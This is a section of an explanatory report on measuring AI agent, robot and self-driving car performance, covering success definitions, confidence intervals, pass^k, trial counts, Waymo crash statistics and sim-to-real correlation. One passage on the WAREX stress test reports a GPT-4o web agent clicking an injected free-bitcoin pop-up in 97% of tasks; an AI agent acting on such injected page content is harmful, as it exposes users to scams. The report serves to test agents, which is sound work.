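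These measures take a lot of work. OSWorld 2.0 has about 2,900 checkpoints for 108 tasks. To check them, two annotators independently completed each task, which would take roughly 350 hours if each attempt took the median time of 1.6 hours. Several agents then ran the tasks to expose remaining faults. Gan and colleagues had to keep screenshots from before and after every action, and only some of the runs had two independent reviewers. On a physical robot, someone has to watch each stage or install sensors that can detect it. Process measures can also penalise an unusual but valid method, which is why OSWorld 2.0 does not prescribe the order of its checkpoints.

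### Matching the definitions before comparing

Before comparing two scores, an evaluator should write down for each one what must be true at the end of an episode, which errors during it count, how much credit partial completion gets, and who or what judges success. If the scores differ on any of these, the evaluator should re-score both sets of episodes under a shared definition. A sensible default for the main comparison is strict success, meaning that the agent reached the whole goal and committed none of the serious violations listed in advance for its domain. The evaluator should compare partial scores separately, using checkpoints that represent similar shares of the work.

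Re-scoring often doesn't require new runs. ServiceNow's version of WebArena stores the agent's answer and its network traffic, so anyone with those files can apply a new checker later. CARLA's result files list every infraction on every route, which is enough to turn a driving score into a strict success rate. People should then judge a sample of passes and failures from both domains, without seeing the checker's verdicts, to estimate how often it wrongly passes or fails an episode. Where the records are missing, or a benchmark publishes only a ranking, a report can list the two results side by side but should not subtract one from the other or say which domain is ahead.

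## Counting trials and measuring rare failures

Two scores can use the same definition of success but rest on very different amounts of evidence. A robot that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and a web agent that succeeds in 88 of 110 both score 80%. But the robot's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%, while the web agent's is probably between 72% and 86%.

Success rates are also less useful for comparing agents when they are close to 100%. A rate near 50% is useful for comparing two web agents, because a better agent has plenty of room to score higher. But any car fit for public use completes more than 99.99% of its trips without hurting anyone, so the important differences between such cars are in failures so rare that an ordinary test may not include one.

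### Intervals for the ICLWorld scores

A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of trials. If evaluators repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. For counts of successes, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot tasks with ten trials each:

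( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives a sensible interval even for a perfect record, such as 72% to 100% after 10 successes in 10 trials.

In ICLWorld, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 90 of 110 computer tasks and 13 of 50 robot tasks with text rules. The formula gives (0.836 ± 0.074) / 1.035, or roughly 74 to 88%, for the computer tasks and (0.298 ± 0.128) / 1.077, or roughly 16 to 40%, for the robot tasks. Combining the two intervals puts the gap between the domains at 40 to 68 percentage points, which chance can't plausibly explain.

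The formula for these intervals assumes the tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks. But Liu and colleagues wrote all the tasks by hand, and the 110 computer tasks share 13 web applications and one desktop. An agent that cannot operate one application may fail several tasks for the same reason, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives.

The intervals also do not show how much the results would vary if the agent repeated the same tasks. Each score is based on one run per task, and one run cannot distinguish a task the agent always completes from one it completes half the time.

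### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs can answer two different questions. A user who can check the results and try again wants to know how often at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which researchers call pass@k. A user who leaves the agent unattended needs every attempt to succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, pass^k, with τ-bench (2024), a simulation of customer service. If *pₜ* is the agent's probability of success on task *t*, then

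pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − *pₜ*)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of *pₜ*ᵏ

An agent with an 80% chance of completing each task has the same average success rate as one that always completes the same 80% of tasks and never completes the rest.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always completes the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |

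The first agent is better for drafting a document that someone will check, because a second attempt usually succeeds if the first fails. The second agent is better for issuing refunds without supervision, especially if its user knows which tasks it cannot do. Pass@k has little meaning when a failure cannot be undone.

The robot benchmark LIBERO-Agent counts a task as a success only if the agent succeeds in all three attempts, which is a form of pass^k. Its scores should not be compared with single-attempt web scores until they are converted, which requires the results of the individual attempts.

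ICLWorld's three rule versions offer a related test of consistency. On a subset of 37 computer tasks with video rules, GPT-6 Astra completed 49% under version A, 49% under version B and 76% under version C, but only 38% under all three. If success under one version had nothing to do with success under another, about 18% of the tasks would have passed all three. The agent's successes therefore cluster on certain tasks, as they do for the second agent in the table, though less completely. (This is not quite pass^3, because the rule changes between attempts.)

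A research group at Princeton University runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. One of its tables ranks agents on *Online Mind2Web*, a test of 300 tasks on live websites. Each of the 22 entries comes from a single run. The top score is 42.3%, and its 95% interval of 37 to 48% includes the next five scores. The group has paused adding models to its leaderboards while it works on measuring reliability.

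In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task in two sets of benchmark tasks. The GAIA set has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning. The τ-bench set has only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

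Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of successful runs on a task. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The measure is therefore useful only alongside the success rate, whereas pass^k combines consistency and success rate in one number.

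All the models were only modestly consistent, even with deliberate randomness switched off in every model that allowed it. Some variation remains because rounding errors and server load can change a model's output. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents also took similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

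Besides consistency, the study measures robustness and predictability. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change, and predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Most models performed well despite simulated technical faults, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Recent models estimate their own chance of success more accurately than older ones. Averaged over the three measures, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench over 24 months and barely at all on GAIA.

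Newer agents may still fail less often than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues designed most of their measures to be independent of the success rate, so an agent that improves from 50 to 90% can do its job far more dependably without scoring much higher on those measures. The researchers also tested only one harness per benchmark and did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Their study better supports the conclusion that a single run is a poor basis for deciding whether to leave an agent unattended.

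### How many trials a robot needs

Robot trials are slow, so researchers often run only 10 to 50 per task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 24 of 25 trials on a physical robot, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80 to 99% for its success rate. Its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5.

Comparing two robots takes even more trials than measuring one. When both success rates are near 50%, a simple approximation for the number of trials per robot is

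*n* ≈ 3.92 / *d*²

where *d* is the true difference between the rates. This many trials gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of 30 percentage points requires about 44 trials per robot, 20 points requires 98, and 10 points requires 392. *Physical AI* (2026) accordingly warns that 60% against 70% over 20 trials may be noise. It also cites an audit of LIBERO results, which found that many reported improvements were not statistically significant.

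*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is one of the most careful robot evaluations to date. It tested whether training a robot model on hundreds of tasks helps it learn a particular one. The team mainly compared models trained from scratch on a single task with "large behavior models" trained on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations before specialising in the same task. They ran about 1,800 trials on physical two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Each model had 50 physical or 200 simulated trials per task and condition. By the approximation above, this is enough to detect differences of about 28 and 14 points respectively.

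The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, because a task that all models complete or all models fail cannot show which model is better. The absolute scores are therefore a poor measure of how useful the robots are. The team could have raised the scores by placing the objects more predictably or supplying more demonstrations.

### Operators, resets and stopping rules

On a physical robot, the person who runs the trials can influence the result. An operator who knows which model is running may put a mug where it is easier to grasp or judge a doubtful grasp more generously. Lighting and wear also change during the day, which puts the model that runs last at a disadvantage.

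TRI dealt with this by grouping its trials into bundles. In each bundle, every model attempted the task once from the same starting arrangement, in random order, and the operator did not know which model was running. Before each trial, the operator moved the objects until the live camera image matched an overlaid image of the intended scene. This matching worked less well for tall objects, food and anything the robot had cut or mixed.

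People also made mistakes in scoring. A separate group reviewed about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical trials, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them. That error rate matters little for a robot that succeeds half the time, but for a robot that fails once in 200 trials, scoring errors would outnumber real failures.

The rule for ending a trial had a far larger effect. In simulation, a timer stopped each trial. In the physical trials, operators let the robot continue as long as it was making progress, so it could correct its mistakes. The team later applied the simulation's time limit to recordings of the physical trials. The table shows the success rates for turning a mug the right way up.

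| Model | Operator ends the trial | Simulation's time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on this task only | 84% | 46% |
| Broad training, then specialised | 88% | 50% |

Changing the stopping rule lowered each model's score by 38 points, while the gap between them stayed at 4 points. A comparison between a web agent with a strict step limit and a robot with a patient operator could easily contain an error of about 38 points.

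TRI's trials showed a clear advantage for broad training when the team combined all tasks, but the evidence on individual tasks was often too weak to tell whether it helped. Under normal conditions in simulation, the broadly trained models were significantly better on only 3 of the 16 tasks they had been trained on, even with 200 trials each. With altered lighting, textures and camera positions, they were better on 10 of the 16. The team concludes that many robotics researchers risk measuring statistical noise because they run fewer trials and less careful tests.

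The team used a sequential test to decide whether two models differed, following the framework in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). An ordinary significance test assumes that the researcher fixed the number of trials in advance. If two models perform equally well, someone who checks the results ten times and stops at the first significant difference will wrongly find one in about 19% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. A sequential test sets stricter limits for each check, so the total risk of a false finding stays at 5% no matter when the experiment stops. *Physical AI* reports that one such test, designed for 10 to 50 trials, reduced the number of trials needed by up to 32%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to partial scores, which provide more information per trial.

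TRI also made its statistical tests stricter when it compared more than two models, but it did not adjust them for the number of tasks, so an occasional false difference among the 16 tasks is quite likely. Each result also comes from only one trained copy of a model. Retraining the model on the same data with different random choices could produce a better or worse robot, and the intervals do not account for this variation.

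Running more trials doesn't always add the evidence needed to support a claim. If a robot grasps five unfamiliar mugs ten times each, that is 50 trials but only five mugs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects. This applies to TRI's own tests with new objects, some of which used as few as five versions of the main object. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) simulates a factory where a robot does one job after another without a reset. A dropped part can spoil several later jobs, so the evaluator should count whole runs rather than individual jobs.

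### Zero failures and the rule of three

Unlike hard robot tasks, driving tests may never produce the failures that matter most. If the probability of failure per trial is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. This result is known as the rule of three.

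Suppose a car completed all 220 routes of Bench2Drive without a collision. By the rule of three, its collision rate would be below 3 in 220, or about 1.4% per route. The routes total only 33 kilometres, so the car could still have a collision every 11 kilometres on similar roads. The staged traffic situations make the routes harder than ordinary driving, but a perfect score still would not show whether the car was anywhere near as safe as a human driver.

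*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied the same reasoning to traffic deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

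One fatal crash would raise the distance required to about 435 million miles, even if the fleet was safer than human drivers. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting their cars on sale.

### Waymo's crash record

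A decade later, Waymo reports having driven almost that far without a human driver. Its total up to June 2026 was 271.3 million miles, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers the distance too short for a significant result.

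Less severe crashes are easier to compare because they are more common. The table gives Waymo's rates and its estimates for human drivers. The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, a standard way to find limits for a count of rare events, which Waymo also uses.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo, per million miles (95% interval) | Human drivers, per million miles |
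|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 |

If we take the human rates as exact, Waymo's cars had between 79 and 85% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and between 85 and 99% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second interval is wider because it depends on only three crashes. These differences almost disappear when we express them as success rates. Waymo's cars would complete 99.9997% of five-mile trips without an injury crash, and human drivers would complete 99.998%.

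The rule of three helps interpret results from individual cities. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, which its page lists as a reduction of 100%. But it had driven only 8.6 million miles there, so the true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, more than the human rate of 0.22. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same record. Waymo's record of no such crashes over 67 million miles in Los Angeles is much stronger evidence.

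### Same roads and the same definition of a crash

Crash rates depend heavily on where the cars drive. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Any company could make its cars look safer than a national average by operating only on easy streets. Waymo therefore compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

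The crash rates for self-driving cars and human drivers also have to count the same events. Companies that operate self-driving cars must report even fairly minor crashes to the US road safety regulator, while human drivers fail to report about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for crashes with any injury to allow for the missing reports. If it does this by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, the share of injury crashes that are reported, removing the adjustment would lower the human rate from 3.77 to about 2.56. Waymo's rate would then be 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower.

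Another easy mistake is to compare the number of crashed vehicles in a self-driving fleet with the number of crashes among human drivers. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were in a crash, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the matching human figure is 3.3. A fleet with average safety would appear about 70% worse than human drivers if it were compared with the 1.9 figure.

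An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, supports the general finding. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents from 2021–2024 crash reports, then judged that a person would normally have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Counting all 736 would have made self-driving cars seem to crash about four and a half times as often.

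Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, with an interval of roughly 60 to 76% around the 68% difference. Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. IIHS found that injury crashes were 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82%. But IIHS relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports filed by the companies, so the two results share some data.

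Gizmodo objects that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research on the company's page. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who would prefer more analyses by outsiders but sees no important crash data that Waymo is withholding. Gizmodo also notes that Waymo's cars drove mainly in cities until they gained wider access to freeways in November 2025. This does not bias the comparison, because Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, but the results cannot support a claim about driving in general.

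Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects to the sizes of the data sets. IIHS compared 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human ones. The imbalance doesn't undermine the comparison, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller data set, and the interval of 60 to 76% already reflects that uncertainty. The judgement about which crashes a person would have reported is a more serious weakness, because no interval accounts for possible errors in it.

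The comparison group is also open to debate. The human average includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars, so beating it does not show that a driverless car is safer than an alert driver in a new one. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average vehicle and 90% fewer than newer vehicles. This suggests that the age of the cars explains little of the difference, but it doesn't show how much drunk driving contributes.

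None of this supports a ranking of self-driving companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the federal crash database contains no mileage and that other companies do not publish their own. Without mileage, nobody can calculate those companies' crash rates.

### Disengagements are not crashes

The Tesla time horizon discussed earlier relies on another statistic, the distance between disengagements. A driver may disengage the system to prevent a crash, to correct a wrong turn or just out of nervousness, whereas a crash means that something went wrong despite all precautions, including those of any supervising driver.

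Either a disengagement or a crash can occur without the other. If a car stops correctly at a red light and is hit from behind, a takeover would not have prevented the crash. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. Waymo's taxis have no driver who could disengage the system. In confusing situations, they can send a remote worker a request for information, but such a request is neither a disengagement nor a crash.

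To turn disengagements into expected crashes, an analyst needs to know how many would have ended in a crash if the person had not taken over. Suppose a car has one disengagement every 100 miles, or 10,000 per million miles. If one in 1,000 would have ended in an injury crash, the car alone would have 10 such crashes per million miles, almost three times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. With the same disengagement rate, if one in 10,000 would have ended in an injury crash, the car would have one per million miles, well below the human rate.

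### Failures per attempt and per hour

One way to compare all three domains is to convert every result into failures per attempt and per hour. The table does this for several results from this section and earlier ones. The desktop figures use Claude Opus 4.8's scores on OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0. The supervised car is the invented example from above.

| Result | What counts as a failure | Per attempt | Per hour | Assumptions |
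|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short desktop tasks | Task incomplete | 16.5% | 5 | Every task takes a person two minutes |
| Long desktop tasks, same model | Task incomplete | 79.4% | 0.5 | Every task takes a person 1.6 hours |
| Robot turning a mug, operator ends the trial | Mug not upright | 12% | 7 | One minute per attempt, including the reset |
| Same trials, simulation's time limit | Mug not upright in time | 50% | 30 | The same minute, though trials would be shorter |
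| Supervised car | Human takes over | 5% per trip | 0.4 | Five-mile trips at 40 miles an hour; every takeover was necessary |
| Waymo | Crash with any injury | 1 in 300,000 trips | 1 in 75,000 hours | Five-mile trips at 20 miles an hour; fault ignored |
| Human drivers in Waymo's areas | Crash with any injury | 1 in 53,000 trips | 1 in 13,000 hours | As for Waymo; unreported crashes estimated |

The desktop model fails nearly five times as large a share of long tasks as of short ones, yet its failure rate in the hourly column is only a tenth as high. Fewer long tasks fit in an hour, so a model that failed every one would still have only about 0.6 failures per hour. The desktop hours also measure how long a person would take, so an agent that works faster than a person would have more failures per hour of its own running time.

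The desktop model on long tasks and the supervised car have almost the same hourly failure rate, but the model's failure may be an unfinished expense claim, while the car's may be a driver grabbing the steering wheel. The kind of failure counted can affect the result far more than the system tested. Among cars, counting injury crashes instead of takeovers lowers the hourly rate by a factor of about 30,000, while switching from human drivers to Waymo lowers it by a factor of about six.

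The driving figures also depend on the trip length and speed chosen. Doubling the trip length would double the failures per trip and leave the hourly rate unchanged, while doubling the speed would double only the hourly rate. These choices don't affect the comparison between Waymo and the human drivers, because both rows use the same values, but they do matter when comparing a car with a desktop agent. A comparison across domains should therefore give failures per task and task length for agents and robots, and failures per mile by severity for cars.

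## Checking that a test predicts real use

A test's predictive validity is how closely success in the test correlates with success in real use. If it is low, an evaluator can run many episodes, score them all correctly, and still learn little about how an agent will behave for a customer. Evaluators test web agents, robots and cars in three kinds of setting, and each leaves out a different part of real use.

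| Setting | Examples | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Saved web pages, robot demonstrations, nuScenes drives | Real images, low cost, the same input for every agent | The consequences of the agent's own actions |
| Simulated or self-hosted environments | WebArena, LIBERO, CARLA | Consequences, exact resets, thousands of episodes | The variety of real websites; real friction, images and traffic |
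| Live use | Public websites, physical robots, public roads | The conditions that matter to users | Exact repetition, and failures without cost |

Live tests are the most expensive, so developers mostly use the other two kinds and need to know how well those predict real use.

### Passing a test without the skill

One check works in every setting. The evaluator takes away something that the task ought to require and sees how much the score falls.

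In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a small neural network without cameras or lidar, giving it only data such as the car's speed and recent path. It did about as well as planners that used sensor data, and its average L2 error was about 20% lower. Even planners with cameras may hardly use them. According to *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), when a planner receives the car's speed, acceleration and direction of turn, these largely determine its output on nuScenes.

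Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second and a planner always predicts that the car will keep that speed. On most frames the prediction is nearly perfect. When the driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared for a pedestrian, the predicted position is 1 metre too far ahead after one second, 4 metres after two and 9 metres after three, an average error of 4.7 metres. If this happens in one frame out of a hundred, it adds only about 5 centimetres to the average L2 error, even though the planner might have hit the pedestrian each time.

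*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests as efficient and argues that the real problem is the choice of frames and metrics. The arithmetic partly supports this, since a test made up only of braking and turning would reveal the blind planner's weakness. However, such a test would still not show what a planner does after its own mistakes.

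Robots can take shortcuts in simulation too. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on one of the four LIBERO suites and fell significantly only on the suite of long tasks. The model had apparently learned which movement went with which scene. When they changed the instruction and the goal to another object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object.

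Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025; not the WebArena team) report similar behaviour in *LIBERO-PRO*. Models carried out nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx", and reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer on the table. This is possible because LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved by a few centimetres.

Testing on live websites does not rule out shortcuts either. Developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built an agent that could only type a query into Google, open a result and look for the answer there. It completed 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks without operating the websites.

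The web shortcut is less damaging than the other two. Someone who wants a fact may be happy with an agent that googles it, whereas a car that cannot see and a robot that ignores its instructions are useless. The 51% is therefore misleading only as evidence that agents can navigate websites. ICLWorld's control experiment is the same kind of check, and its result is reassuring because models without the rule almost always failed.

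### Changing the conditions

Evaluators can also change the test without changing the agent. LIBERO-PRO varies the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. Some of these changes reduced models' success rates from more than 90% on the original benchmark to zero. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the object had moved by more than 0.2 units, about 20 centimetres, while the stronger π0.5 kept succeeding until about 0.4 units. A model that could separately put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on failed when given both tasks in a single instruction.

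LIBERO-Plus makes seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the ten models under five of them.

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
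| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |

π0-fast has clearly the weakest original scores of the four models, but it performs best when the camera position changes, while UniVLA almost never succeeds. A buyer relying on the original scores would therefore choose the wrong model unless they could mount the camera exactly where it was in training.

OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points on reworded instructions, but this doesn't show a good grasp of language, because the model could often complete tasks without an instruction. A small drop under some change is evidence of robustness only if the model was using the thing that changed. Fei and colleagues found a better explanation for the resistance to new lighting: some robots have a second camera on the wrist, whose close-up view changes less. With the main camera blacked out, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to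 67% of attempts.

These are results from 2025, and newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that averages 87.8% under the LIBERO-Plus changes and 98.2% on the original tasks. Moved cameras and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult. The strongest competitor under the changes, π0.5, averages only 2.1 points less, but it almost never succeeded when Fu and colleagues gave it LIBERO-PRO instructions that named a different object. The two studies may have trained π0.5 differently. Even so, a high average on one set of changes evidently doesn't show that a model is robust in general. Developers can also tune a model to a published set of changes, as they did to the original tasks.

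*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares each model's score under changed conditions with its own score under normal ones, using the same harness for both. This distinguishes a fragile model from one that was already weak under normal conditions. The normal score still has to appear next to the drop, because a model that starts at 10% can lose only ten percentage points.

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tests web agents by placing a program between the agent and the website. The program can delay a page, replace it with an error message or add a pop-up, without changes to the agent or the benchmark's code. The table shows results for agents built on GPT-4o when they met a network error, first without help and then with an added instruction to refresh the page after temporary errors. REAL is a set of 112 tasks on copies of popular websites.

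| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% |

On WebArena, the agent often gave up at once, taking about three steps per task instead of nearly 13. On WebVoyager, brief advice restored almost all of the lost performance, so the agent could recover from the fault but did not do so unprompted. The same advice did not help on REAL. Kara and colleagues also tested a pop-up offering free bitcoin, which the GPT-4o agent clicked in 97% of the REAL tasks.

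GPT-4o is now an old model. Most of the models in Rabanser and colleagues' study coped well with simulated technical faults, but the faults and tasks were different.

This kind of stress test shows what can go wrong, but it cannot predict performance in real use unless the evaluator knows how often the fault occurs. If one task in 20 had a network error like these, the WebVoyager agent's success rate would fall from 42% to 40%. Similarly, a robot's sensitivity to camera movement matters a great deal in a home, but perhaps not at all in a factory where the camera is bolted to the wall.

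### Comparing simulated and physical robots

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus run entirely in simulation. To check whether simulated results hold for physical robots, researchers run the same policies in simulation and on real hardware, then compare the scores. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) did this for SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot set-ups.

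The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation. If policy *i* has the simulated success rate *xᵢ* and the physical success rate *yᵢ*, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over all policies, then

*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √( Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)² )

It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship and −1 if they lie on a falling line. A developer choosing between policies mainly needs the right order, which the Spearman correlation measures. With *dᵢ* as the difference between a policy's simulated and physical rank, and *n* policies without ties,

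*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*dᵢ*² / ( *n*(*n*² − 1) )

Spearman's measure treats all swaps alike, even those between policies that perform almost equally. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If the simulation puts two policies in the wrong order, their violation is the difference between their physical success rates; otherwise it is zero. MMRV averages each policy's largest violation over all policies, so 0 means a perfect ranking.

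The following example uses four of the policies and two of the tasks. The simulated scores come from an alternative version of SIMPLER that averages results across scenes with different backgrounds, table textures and lighting.

| Policy | Picking up a can: physical | Simulated | Drawers: physical | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 89.8% | 87.0% | 32.3% |
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 81.3% | 79.6% | 26.7% |
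| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 49.0% | 63.0% | 29.4% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 82.3% | 48.1% | 35.3% |

For the drawers, the simulation ranks RT-2-X first, although it is last on the physical robot. The fully trained RT-1 is 38.9 points better than RT-2-X in reality, and this gap is the largest violation for both. The largest violation is 31.5 points for the partly trained RT-1 and 16.6 for RT-1-X. The four average about 31 points, so the MMRV is 0.31.

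| Task | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a can | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Opening and closing drawers | −0.53 | −0.40 | 0.31 |

The three policies that the simulation puts in the wrong order on the can task are within 6.7 points of one another on the physical robot. That is a difference of five trials out of 75, which could easily be chance. The low MMRV reflects how small these differences are, but the Spearman correlation makes the can task look almost as useless as the drawer task. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends using all three measures together, because the Pearson correlation is also unstable when the policies have similar physical scores.

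The drawer results are much better in the main version of SIMPLER, which looks more like the real scene. Li and colleagues put a photograph of the actual room behind the simulated objects and gave the cabinet and the robot arm realistic surfaces. Over six policies, the Pearson correlation for the drawers was 0.94 in this version and 0.49 in the alternative one, and the MMRV was 0.03 compared with 0.24. Averaged over three tasks, the correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.31 for the corresponding open-loop test, which measures how far a policy's outputs are from a human demonstrator's. *AutoEval* (2025) found that policies that matched recorded demonstrations more closely tended to do worse on physical robots.

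SIMPLER also predicted a result that was later checked on a physical robot. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the colouring of the robot's arm. Li and colleagues then wrapped the physical arm in gift paper, and performance again fell more for Octo-Base than for RT-1-X. This is stronger evidence than a correlation calculated afterwards, because the physical result could have contradicted the simulation.

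However, a high correlation doesn't mean that success rates in simulation match those in reality. If every policy succeeded exactly half as often in simulation, *r* would still be 1. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee the right result for a new policy. *AutoEval* reports that another policy, Open-π0, did very poorly at putting an aubergine in a sink in simulation but often succeeded at the real task. SIMPLER's tasks mostly involve rigid objects, so its correlation cannot be extended to folding towels.

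How researchers combine tasks can also affect the result. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its Pearson and Spearman correlations over 16 method-task pairs. This gives a steadier estimate than four points per task, but if some tasks are easy both in simulation and in reality, the correlation can be high even when the simulation misranks the methods within every task. *H2RBench* therefore also reports the rank violation for each task.

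Building SIMPLER's scenes took a lot of manual work. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates scene building. Its software takes a video of a robot at work, estimates the camera's position, turns the objects into three-dimensional models and uses a language model to guess their physical properties. The paper compares six policies in 100 such scenes and in hundreds of altered versions, using a model's estimates of progress and more than 8,500 human judgements about which of two videos showed the better attempt. The policies did worse in scenes from outside their training data, but their ranking stayed much the same. That stability is useful, but an error shared by all the scenes, such as wrong friction, would leave the ranking just as stable, so agreement with physical trials has to be measured separately.

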